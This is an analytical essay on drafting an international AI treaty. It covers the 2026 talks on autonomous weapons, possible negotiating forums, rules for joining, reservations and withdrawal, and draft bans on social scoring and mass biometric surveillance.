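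The ban on cluster munitions came about the same way a decade later. In November 2006 the weapons convention's review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started a process in Oslo with willing states. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out.

In 2011 the United States and other large military powers tried to add a weaker protocol on cluster munitions to the weapons convention. About fifty states, many of them parties to the new ban, refused because the protocol would have given legal cover to weapons that the ban prohibited. This time the consensus rule helped the humanitarian side by letting these states block the protocol.

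The parties to the weapons convention adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That was 23 years before the November 2026 talks, though some press reports on the talks wrongly stated that the convention had made no law for 30 years. The convention has not banned a new type of weapon since 1995, because the 2003 protocol prohibits none. It instead requires parties to clear unexploded shells and bombs after the fighting, to record where they used them, and to help affected countries.

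### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The latest attempt to add an AI protocol to an existing framework concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. An expert group under the weapons convention had discussed them for years. According to the UN's disarmament office, the group's mandate was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). In September 2026 the group agreed on a set of elements, after the United States and Russia weakened it.

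In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed moving to real negotiations. Their plan was to hold 25 days of talks in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, which would be the convention's sixth, by that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal listed no prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower timetable, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028.

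Løvold reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October, in a General Assembly committee, for a resolution calling for negotiations. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The General Assembly could only request negotiations, because the decision belonged to the weapons convention's 128 parties, meeting in Geneva from 16 November. Any one of them could block it.

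The first disputes were about procedure. The day before the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Delegates moved into informal sessions to get around the Russian veto. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites a Politico report that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

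The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding text by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the mandate became weaker at nearly every stage. The table follows Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and agrees with news agencies' reports of the outcome.

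| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
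| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was or how it would fit under a convention that is already a framework. Presumably it would have contained general duties and left the specific rules to another negotiation, so states would have needed three rounds of agreement and ratification before any weapon was illegal. An AI convention should avoid this by requiring every protocol to contain at least one specific obligation.

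The majority made most of the concessions. According to Stanciuc, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow any negotiation. This is a strong position under consensus, since nobody can persuade a delegation that has no instructions to negotiate.

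Under the final decision, a group of government experts will report in 2028. The parties would then have to decide, again by consensus, whether to make the result a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, argued that it showed diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. One diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

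Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons enabled atrocities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC 2026).

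Nakamitsu has a point if one compares the two mandates. The experts previously had to list elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself by a set date. The word "elaborate" is also less of a defeat than it sounds. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. The serious loss in Geneva was the omission of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, because without them a set of voluntary guidelines would fulfil it.

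The campaigners are therefore closer to the truth about the likely outcome, because the states that removed those words can also veto the result in 2028. A voting rule might have changed this. If all 98 supporters were parties and voted for the text, they would have made up 77% of the 128 parties, enough for a two-thirds or even a three-quarters majority. But some might have withdrawn their support when they saw the actual prohibitions, and a protocol adopted that way would have started without Russia or the United States.

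Autonomous weapons are also a particularly hard subject because armies are already using early versions in a war. A frontier-risk prohibition would probably meet similar resistance, because some of the same governments would have to restrict a technology they regard as a source of power.

### A new negotiation at the United Nations

The weapons convention would be a poor forum for either family of AI prohibitions because it covers only weapons. Governments that want universal membership would more naturally ask the UN General Assembly to convene a new negotiation. The Assembly decides by majority and can set the rules of procedure for the conference it creates.

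This route lets states seek consensus without depending on it. The conference that negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international sales of conventional weapons, required consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block the final text in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014. The Assembly had adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in the same way in 1996, after India blocked it in Geneva.

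The cybercrime negotiations are a closer model for an AI treaty. The committee had to seek consensus, but it could adopt provisions by a two-thirds vote if that failed. At the final session in August 2024, Iran called for votes on deleting human rights safeguards and lost them. The General Assembly adopted the convention that December without a vote. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have used its veto to bargain for weaker safeguards.

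Majority rule can also work against human rights. Russia started the cybercrime process by winning a vote over the opposition of the United States and the European Union. Many governments that use AI to watch their citizens would vote on a surveillance protocol, and they might prefer a definition of forbidden surveillance narrow enough to permit their own. Supporters of strict use bans should count likely votes before asking for universal participation.

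A vote to adopt a treaty achieves little if the states it most needs to bind stay out. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since. Supporters argue that the treaty adds to the stigma against the weapons, which may be true over decades. A frontier-risk protocol with the same membership would leave every leading AI developer free to continue.

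### Protocols to the Council of Europe's AI convention

A framework convention on AI already exists. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention contains general principles and duties to assess risks, and it creates a conference of the parties.

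The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has no outright bans. The closest provision is Article 16(4), which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers banning social scoring and decides against it has complied. Supporters of a rights protocol could still build on the clause, since the parties have already accepted that some uses may deserve prohibition and a protocol could name them.

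The exemptions in Article 3 are a bigger problem. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. Governments often justify mass surveillance on security grounds, so a protocol that kept this exemption could exempt much of what it was meant to forbid.

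The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but it lets each party choose how to deal with other private actors. A party must address the risks from those actors "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, and it declares whether it will apply the convention's own duties to them or take other measures. Negotiators left this open largely because the United States and some others did not want direct obligations for companies. The arrangement would suit a ban on social scoring by public authorities, but not a rule for the companies that build frontier models.

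Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights. Frontier-risk prohibitions are often meant to apply at that stage. A protocol can extend the scope of its parent convention, but one containing such a prohibition would have to undo so much of Article 3 that a separate treaty would be simpler.

Council of Europe members, the European Union and the eleven outside states that helped to write the convention can sign it directly. The eleven include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Argentina. All other countries, including China, India, Brazil and every African country, must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. A single party could therefore exclude China, even though the convention needs China's participation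 to be useful against frontier risks.

Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. In the first year, more than a dozen states and the European Union signed, including the United States under President Biden, but none ratified. The Council's treaty list gives the current number of ratifications, which matters to drafters considering this route because no outsider can accede until the convention has the required five.

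Adopting a protocol would be comparatively easy. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can open a treaty for signature with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. Russia has had no vote on the committee since the Council expelled it in 2022, and the United States has none because it is only an observer.

The Council has also used an optional protocol to solve a very similar problem. When it negotiated its 2001 convention on cybercrime, several European governments wanted to criminalise racist material online. The United States could not accept this because of its constitutional protection of speech, so the drafters put the offence in a separate protocol, finished in 2003. Countries on several continents have joined the convention. The United States ratified it in 2006 but has never joined the protocol. This is good evidence that one parent treaty can survive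 a disagreement about rights, although the parent in that case had detailed duties of its own, on crimes that nearly every government wanted to prosecute.

### A coalition that opens its treaty to others

A third route, modeled on the Ottawa and Oslo processes, is for willing states to write a strong text quickly and invite everyone else to join. Many supporters of rules on autonomous weapons now want to try it. Løvold concludes that states will have to pursue protection outside the weapons convention. The News International reports that former military officials are among those who think governments should consider a new process.

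The clearest advantage of negotiating among states that already support a ban is speed. The landmine coalition agreed on its text in September 1997, about eleven months after Axworthy's call, and the cluster munitions coalition took about eighteen months. Both moved quickly partly because participants had to endorse the aim of a ban before negotiating, which kept out states that wanted to prevent one.

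The method should work reasonably well for use bans, which depend on reciprocity as little as the mine ban does. A state that clears its mines protects its own farmers whatever its neighbours do. A coalition could also set a standard without the approval of governments that practise mass surveillance. Those governments would probably stay out, however, and their citizens would gain little beyond a standard to cite.

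Members of the landmine treaty destroyed millions of stockpiled mines even though the largest military powers never joined. A frontier-risk treaty would achieve almost nothing without the United States and China, because the most capable systems are built there. A coalition could have some leverage through the hardware supply chain. For example, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips is in the Netherlands. Using that leverage against an ally would be a much larger step than signing a ban, and no government has offered to do so.

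### A combination that could work

The two families of prohibitions suit different forums. For use bans, a UN negotiation that allows adoption by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails offers the widest membership. A coalition or a Council of Europe protocol is a reasonable second choice if the UN text becomes too weak. For frontier risks, agreement between the states with the leading developers matters more than how many states vote in favor.

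One UN parent treaty could accommodate both if its article on protocols did the following:

- required the conference of the parties to seek consensus on a protocol until a fixed date, and then allowed two thirds of the parties present and voting to adopt it
- let a simple majority settle the agenda and other procedural disputes, and guaranteed observers the right to speak, so that no state could repeat Russia's tactics in Geneva
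- allowed any group of parties to draft a protocol and submit it to the conference

The major powers might refuse a parent treaty that lets states adopt protocols by vote. Drafters can answer that an outvoted state owes nothing under a protocol it hasn't ratified. Governments may still worry about the political pressure of losing a vote by a large margin, which is presumably why the United States and Russia fought so hard over a mandate that could not have bound them without their consent. If the only alternative to a parent treaty that requires consensus is no parent treaty, supporters of the use bans would probably do better with a coalition of their own.

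The right to submit a draft matters most for frontier risks, because it would let the United States and China agree on a text privately before a hundred other governments began to amend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty started in roughly this way, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other states then won changes, including a duty on the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

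## Writing the parent treaty and the rules for joining and leaving

The article on protocols is one of about twenty that a parent treaty needs. Drafters can copy most of the others from older conventions with little argument. They should take more care over the rules for joining and leaving, even though these look like boilerplate, because they can determine whether one family of AI prohibitions causes the other to lose members.

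### The contents of the parent

The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a good model for a parent treaty with few duties. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) has 21 articles and two annexes, but it sets no limits on any chemical. Article 2 obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from changes to the ozone layer, as far as their means allow. They must control an activity only "should it be found" that it has adverse effects or probably will. A government could have complied for years without cutting its factories' production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

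The duties on research and reporting are more definite. One annex lists scientific questions to study, measurements to take and substances that might affect the ozone layer. The list includes CFCs, methane, hydrogen and water, in no order of priority, so governments that disagreed about which chemicals to blame could still agree to study them all. Under the other annex, parties exchange data on the production, use, import and export of those substances, and on production capacity. A body that receives confidential data must not disclose it and must aggregate it before passing it on, which gives companies' secrets some protection.

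An AI parent could follow the same outline with a few additions.

| Clause | Vienna Convention | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect health and the environment from changes to the ozone layer | Prevent AI catastrophes and serious violations of human rights through AI |
| Definitions | Seven, including "party" and "protocol" | "AI system", "party" and "protocol"; each protocol defines what it bans |
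| General duty | Appropriate measures, with freedom to go further at home | The same, plus one specific ban, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| Reporting | National measures; production, capacity and trade | National measures; data centre capacity, trade in AI chips, serious incidents, state purchases of surveillance systems |
| Conference | First meeting within a year of entry into force | The same |
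| Secretariat | The UN Environment Programme at first, then an existing organisation that the conference chooses | The UN secretariat at first; any protocol can give it more work |
| Scientific advice | The conference reviews the science with help from existing bodies | The UN's scientific panel on AI reports to the conference |
| Disputes | Negotiation, mediation, then non-binding conciliation | The same, unless a protocol has its own procedure |
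| Protocols | The conference may adopt them | A list of protocols to negotiate, with a date for each |

Both AI protocols would need the reported data. Nobody can set a sensible limit on training without knowing roughly how much computing power each country has, and a committee supervising a surveillance ban would want to know what governments have bought.

It is hard to tell how much the reporting duties helped in the ozone case. The convention entered into force a year after negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol, so governments had no duty to report this data while they were negotiating the limits. The science came from assessments and workshops that UN agencies and national bodies such as NASA had already organised. An AI parent treaty could avoid this gap through provisional application, in which signatories agree to apply part of a treaty before it enters into force. Provisional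 application suits reporting duties fairly well, although some governments would need a new law to make companies disclose their capacity.

The "should it be found" wording would suit AI, because governments disagree about which dangers are real. But the Vienna Convention leaves open who makes the finding. An AI parent treaty could assign this to the scientific panel and require the conference to debate each finding within, say, six months. Cass-Beggs and colleagues put a scientific commission in their safety protocol, alongside a political council, a standards agency, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. The parent treaty is a better place for the commission, because the rights protocol will sometimes need scientific advice too, for example to judge whether a system is more persuasive than human experts.

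The original text of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) shows the risk of a parent treaty that requires too little. It provides for no regular conferences, secretariat or reporting. A party could ask for a conference if nobody had convened one within ten years of entry into force, and the first review conference met only in 1995. The text also includes no way to check compliance. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to verify alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on one. According to the United Nations' list of parties and declarations, China complained on signing that the lack of verification weakened the convention's binding force, and the United States recorded that it had strongly supported special compliance procedures. An AI parent treaty can leave verification to its protocols,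 but it should require every protocol to name a supervisory body and give that body a source of evidence.

The Vienna dispute clause is deliberately weak. A state may declare in advance that it accepts arbitration or the International Court of Justice. If two parties have not accepted the same procedure, either can demand a conciliation commission, but both only have to consider its award in good faith. This is enough for disputes about late reports, but a frontier-risk protocol would need a faster process.

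Drafters should also copy the Vienna rule on observers, which admits qualified organisations unless a third of the parties present object. This would prevent a single government from excluding them, as Russia did in Geneva. Given the climate parties' experience, drafters should not require the conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus.

The Vienna text has no equivalent to the list of protocols with dates. The diplomats who adopted the convention passed a separate resolution asking for a CFC protocol, if possible in 1987, and governments met that date. In 1995 the climate parties gave themselves until 1997, and they adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. But the pandemic negotiators missed the deadline for their annex. A deadline alone doesn't guarantee agreement, so the fallback to a two-thirds vote should take effect on each protocol's date.

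### Four rules for joining

Drafters have to decide whether a state must join the parent treaty before it can join a protocol, and how many protocols it must accept. Existing treaties use four rules, some of which drafters can combine.

Under free choice, a party to the parent treaty may join as many protocols as it likes, including none. This rule applies by default if the treaty sets no minimum.

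A state that joins the weapons convention must accept "any two or more" of its protocols and can add others later. The United States joined in 1995 with two of the original three, on undetectable fragments and on mines, and accepted the third, on incendiary weapons, in 2009. France joined with the same two in 1988 and accepted the third in 2002. On the UN's list, 90 of the 128 parties have accepted all three original protocols, 28 have accepted two, eight have accepted one, and two have accepted none. The last ten presumably reached the minimum of two by accepting later protocols, which the ICRC's model form for new members allows.

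So the minimum has probably not forced many states to do anything. Most accepted more than it required, and the others could easily accept the protocol on fragments, because it bans a weapon that armies hardly used. The rule would work even less well for AI. With only two protocols, a minimum of two would require states to accept everything. A minimum of one would exclude only the states that want neither protocol, and those states are worth having in the conference and its reporting system. A minimum would make more sense if the framework had more protocols, but governments could then meet it by accepting the easiest ones.

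Under the ozone and climate treaties, a state can join a protocol only if it also belongs to the parent treaty. Article 16 of the Vienna Convention lets a state join both at the same time, and allows only a protocol's parties to make decisions about that protocol. This voting rule would be useful for AI, because states outside the frontier-risk protocol could not vote to change its limits. Requiring states to join the parent gives every protocol a common set of duties and means more states help pay for the secretariat, but it may deter governments that object to the parent's human rights language. Villalobos and Maas note that some framework conventions have "implementation agreements", which, unlike ordinary protocols, are open to states outside the parent.

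The Convention on the Rights of the Child has protocols that work this way. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* lists health care, education and freedom of speech among the convention's many subjects. The United States signed the convention in 1995 and has never ratified it, but in 2002 it joined two of the protocols, on child soldiers and on the sale of children. The child soldiers protocol is open to accession "by any State" (United Nations, 2000). States that have joined only the protocol report to the convention's committee every five years, while states that have joined both cover the protocol in their regular reports on the convention.

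In its first report to the United Nations on child soldiers, the American government stated that ratifying the protocol gave it no rights or obligations under the convention. It still submitted to examination by the committee, which criticised it. This is good evidence that a state that rejects the parent treaty can still join a protocol and accept its supervision. It is weaker evidence that open protocols persuade states to change their behaviour, because, according to the same report, American law already met the protocol's standards.

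The weapons convention has a looser arrangement for states that have not joined at all. Under Article 7, if such a state accepts and applies a protocol in a conflict and notifies the depositary, the protocol's parties must apply it towards that state. A frontier-risk protocol could include a similar arrangement for a government that wants to comply but cannot get a treaty through its parliament. Supporters should treat this as a stopgap, since the next government could probably end it by written notice.

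### Eight protocols on air pollution

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution shows how much membership can vary when states are free to choose which protocols to join. European and North American governments adopted it in 1979 to deal with acid rain and other cross-border pollution. The polluting states refused any targets for sulphur, so parties to the parent treaty agreed only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, says this vagueness was arguably a strength because it brought the polluters into the process. The convention now has 51 parties and eight protocols, according to UNECE, the UN regional commission that runs it.

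In 1984 Sweden and a group of like-minded states, known as the 30% Club, declared that they would cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. The first sulphur protocol made the same cut binding a year later. Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Yugoslavia stayed out, and the others went ahead without them. The United States did join other protocols, and by 2006 it belonged to four of the eight, including those on nitrogen oxides and heavy metals, according to the State Department's *Treaties in Force* (2006).

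The table shows the year in which each of the first six countries in alphabetical order joined the parent treaty and three of its protocols. The dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's pages on the parent treaty, *Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution*, and on the protocols for shared monitoring, nitrogen oxides, and several pollutants together (the Gothenburg Protocol).

| State | Parent (1979) | Monitoring (1984) | Nitrogen oxides (1988) | Gothenburg (1999) |
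|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 2005 | 2011 | 2009 | No |
| Armenia | 1997 | 2014 | No | Signed only |
| Austria | 1982 | 1987 | 1990 | 2024 |
| Azerbaijan | 2002 | No | No | No |
| Belarus | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 | No |
| Belgium | 1982 | 1987 | 2000 | 2007 |

Membership falls from six countries to five, four and then two as the duties become more demanding. This is a small sample, but Byrne also describes poor participation in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. States accept paying for shared measuring stations more readily than a national ceiling on emissions. An AI framework would probably show the same pattern, with many states in the reporting system and far fewer under strict limits.

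Some states do join later. Austria ratified the Gothenburg Protocol almost 25 years after signing it. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that Italy ratified it on 24 December 2025, two years after the parties had started to revise it. Waiting that long is tolerable for a ban on social scoring, since each country that joins protects more people, but it would be useless for a frontier-risk protocol.

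Byrne thinks a core group moving ahead may be better for the environment than no international standards. This seems right, although the results are hard to attribute to the protocols. Compliance has generally been good, but some scholars think parties met the 30% sulphur target mainly because heavy industry declined and energy policy changed for other reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 states are deciding whether to join. Fifty would accept both AI protocols, 20 only the rights protocol, 20 only the frontier-risk protocol, and 10 neither. If states can choose which protocols to join, each protocol will have 70 parties.

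Now suppose that a state must accept both protocols or neither. The 50 states that wanted both still join. Of the 40 that wanted only one, some number *c* accept both and the rest join neither, so each protocol has 50 + *c* parties. That matches the 70 parties each had under free choice only if *c* is 20, or half of the 40. Even then, only 70 states have accepted at least one protocol, compared with 90 under free choice.

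Half is a lot to expect, because a treaty made up mostly of prohibitions has less to offer than a trade agreement does. Packages of this kind can work when membership is valuable enough. In 1994, governments that wanted to join the new World Trade Organization had to accept nearly all of its agreements together, and most did to gain access to markets.

Counting parties also gives every state equal weight. Suppose state A, one of the 20 that want only the frontier-risk protocol, has 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the other 99 states share the rest equally. Under free choice, A and 69 others join, so the frontier-risk protocol covers 60% + 69 × (40% ÷ 99), or about 88% of computing power. If 30 of the 40 concede under the package rule but A refuses, the protocol has 80 parties, ten more than under free choice, but covers 80 × (40% ÷ 99), or about 32%.

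Even those percentages probably understate the damage. A could build the forbidden system alone, and some of the 80 might then leave rather than fall further behind. For frontier risks, the share of computing power inside the protocol is therefore a much better measure than the number of member countries, and drafters can also use it in the entry-into-force threshold. For the rights protocol, population is the natural measure, since A's absence would mainly affect A's own people.

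The example supports letting states choose which protocols to join, with no minimum number. It also supports opening the frontier-risk protocol to states that have not joined the parent, since A might object to the parent's human rights language as much as to the rights protocol. Governments might then skip the parent, leaving it with little money and few members. Negotiators can reduce that risk by requiring outside parties to report to the secretariat and pay a share of its costs. Requiring states to join the parent before the rights protocol would do little harm, because a state that accepts a ban on mass surveillance is unlikely to object to a general duty to protect rights.

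### Reservations

A state that joins an agreement can still use a reservation to exempt itself from key provisions. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer forbids all reservations. If a treaty is silent, the general law of treaties allows any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and there is usually no court to decide whether a reservation is compatible.

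The weapons convention's protocol on incendiary weapons shows how reservations can weaken a prohibition. It prohibits all air attacks with such weapons on military targets among civilians. When the United States accepted the protocol in January 2009, it reserved the right to attack such targets where it judged that incendiary weapons would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Austria, Cyprus, Denmark and Finland were among the states that objected, and Belgium argued that the reservation could leave the protocol without any useful effect. But Austria, Belgium and Cyprus added that the protocol would still apply between them and the United States, so their objections made little practical difference.

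Reservations would do more harm to the frontier-risk protocol than to the rights protocol. Reservations are reciprocal in treaty law, so if one state exempts its military training runs, every other party may do the same in its dealings with that state, and the limit soon restrains nobody. A reservation to a surveillance ban would not lead other states to exempt themselves in the same way.

The simplest rule is to forbid reservations to the parent treaty and to the core prohibitions of both protocols. Governments can partly get around such a rule by attaching "understandings", which state how they interpret the text. The United States attached several to the child soldiers protocol, including a narrow reading of what it means to take a direct part in hostilities. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child concluded that these amounted to a reservation and asked the United States to withdraw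 them, but it kept them. It would help to give a supervisory body explicit authority to decide whether an understanding is really a reservation, though some governments would refuse to join on those terms.

Prohibiting all reservations could also cause trouble for the ban most likely to go into the parent treaty. When the United States joined the protocol on the sale of children in 2002, it added an understanding about the term "child pornography" (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). That same year, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images of this kind because it covered material that was not obscene and involved no real child. Negotiators should settle the definition with that ruling in mind, or the United States may be unable to ratify the parent treaty.

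Where states differ, declarations like those in the child soldiers protocol work better than reservations. Each party must declare a minimum age for voluntary recruitment when it joins. It can strengthen the declaration later, but the protocol has no procedure for weakening it. A rights protocol could similarly require each party to declare its permitted exceptions to a face recognition ban when it joins, and provide a procedure only for narrowing them.

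### Leaving

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention (World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so it is still a party in December 2026. No other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

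Under Article 25 of the climate convention, a party that leaves the convention is also treated as having left every protocol it had joined. The ozone and weapons conventions have the same rule. The rule ends no protocol membership for the United States, which never ratified Kyoto and had already left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after the notice in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025). But leaving the convention makes it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement. The United States could rejoin within about a month in early 2021 because it was still a party to the convention. A future president will have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that needs a new Senate vote.

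An AI treaty should not copy this clause for frontier risks. Its supporters can fairly say that governments are less likely to leave the parent lightly if they would also lose the protocols. But a government that withdraws from dozens of treaties at once may not weigh each protocol separately. It could leave an AI framework because it dislikes UN conferences or a sentence about surveillance, and would then no longer be bound by the limits on dangerous systems. If the frontier-risk protocol stayed in force for a party until it withdrew from that protocol separately, the party would have to decide explicitly to give up the limits. The protocol would need its own definitions, budget and dispute procedure to work without the parent, which would take more drafting but would not be difficult.

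The conventions also differ on when a party can withdraw. A party to the ozone convention cannot give notice in its first four years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The climate convention has the same rule with an initial period of three years. The weapons convention allows notice at any time, and withdrawal again takes effect a year later, but a state at war when the year ends stays bound until the fighting and any occupation are over.

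Rights treaties can go further and leave out a withdrawal clause, as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does. When North Korea tried to leave the covenant in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if all the other parties agreed. Supporters of the use bans might seek the same arrangement. The states with leading AI developers would almost certainly not join a frontier-risk protocol without a withdrawal clause, because each would want a way out if a rival cheated.

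For that protocol, a year's notice with no initial period is a reasonable starting point. The main danger is that a government gives notice and spends the year preparing a system to finish as soon as it leaves, so inspections should continue during that year. The protocol could also adapt the weapons convention's wartime rule. If a large training run is under way when the year ends, the protocol would still apply to that run until it finished and inspectors had examined the result. Similarly, the child soldiers protocol lets its committee continue to examine any matter it took up before the state left.

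## Drafting a protocol on rights-violating uses and its supervision

The rights protocol is probably the easier of the two to draft, because governments have already rejected some of the practices in a non-binding text and UN committees have supervised human rights treaties for decades. Most of the difficulties come from the proposed bans on social scoring, mass biometric surveillance (identifying people in public by their faces or other bodily features) and manipulative AI.

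### What states have endorsed and what they resist

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, has one sentence on forbidden uses: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It defines neither practice and gives no exceptions, and states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis". Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text called these technologies invasive but named no country. The United States took no part in the decision because it was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023.

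So the sentence is good evidence that few governments will defend these practices in public, but weak evidence that they would accept a binding ban. Other paragraphs of UNESCO's text may help a drafter more. The text treats trade and financing as stages in the life of an AI system. It recommends giving people the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, letting outsiders audit systems, and possibly requiring operators to share code or datasets when the threat to human rights is serious. States that endorsed the text in 2021 can't easily call the same duties new.

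Governments tend to resist binding rules by narrowing their scope. The best-documented case is the Council of Europe's AI convention. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. It lists the exemptions for companies, which the United States wanted, and for national security among the main compromises. The security exemption appealed to more governments, and even the European Union's AI Act, which bans several uses, does not apply to national security. Governments want to keep intelligence methods secret, and those with large AI industries worry about slowing those industries down. China was absent from the talks. It belonged to UNESCO when that organization adopted its AI recommendation, although Chinese police use face recognition on a very large scale. Negotiators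 should therefore expect to argue mainly about exceptions and much less about the principle.

### Social scoring

A possible text is:

> No party shall allow a public authority, or anyone acting for it, to use an automated system to rate people on their behaviour or character and then treat them worse, either in an unrelated matter or out of proportion to what they did.

The last two conditions adapt wording from the EU's AI Act. Without them, the ban would cover exam marks and the points drivers get for speeding. The word "unrelated" will cause most disputes. If a city moves people with parking fines down the list for public housing, it can argue that fines show how reliable a tenant will be. The protocol should require the authority to prove the connection, because an applicant has no access to the data that could disprove it.

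The text refers to an "automated system" because a government could otherwise replace its AI with a spreadsheet that adds up points and claim to have complied.

As written, the scoring ban binds only public authorities and their contractors. A bank or a letting platform can do similar damage with a private score, but it would be hard to ban all private scoring without also banning ordinary credit checks. A reasonable compromise is to extend the ban to companies that control access to housing, work, credit or transport.

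This ban needs no exception for policing or national security. Police can investigate a suspect with ordinary evidence, and no investigation requires a general rating of the population.

An export ban would be difficult to apply to the product itself, since a scoring system is mostly ordinary database software plus rules that the buyer chooses. A better rule would forbid companies to design, adapt or operate a system for a customer when they know, or should know, that the customer will use it for prohibited scoring.

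### Mass biometric surveillance

Here the exceptions matter more than the ban:

> No party shall allow anyone to identify people by their bodily features in places open to the public, live or from recordings, unless a judge has authorised a search for a particular person.

The text covers recordings because a ban on live identification alone would let police save the footage and search it an hour later. It binds companies as well as the state because shops and stadiums also use identification systems.

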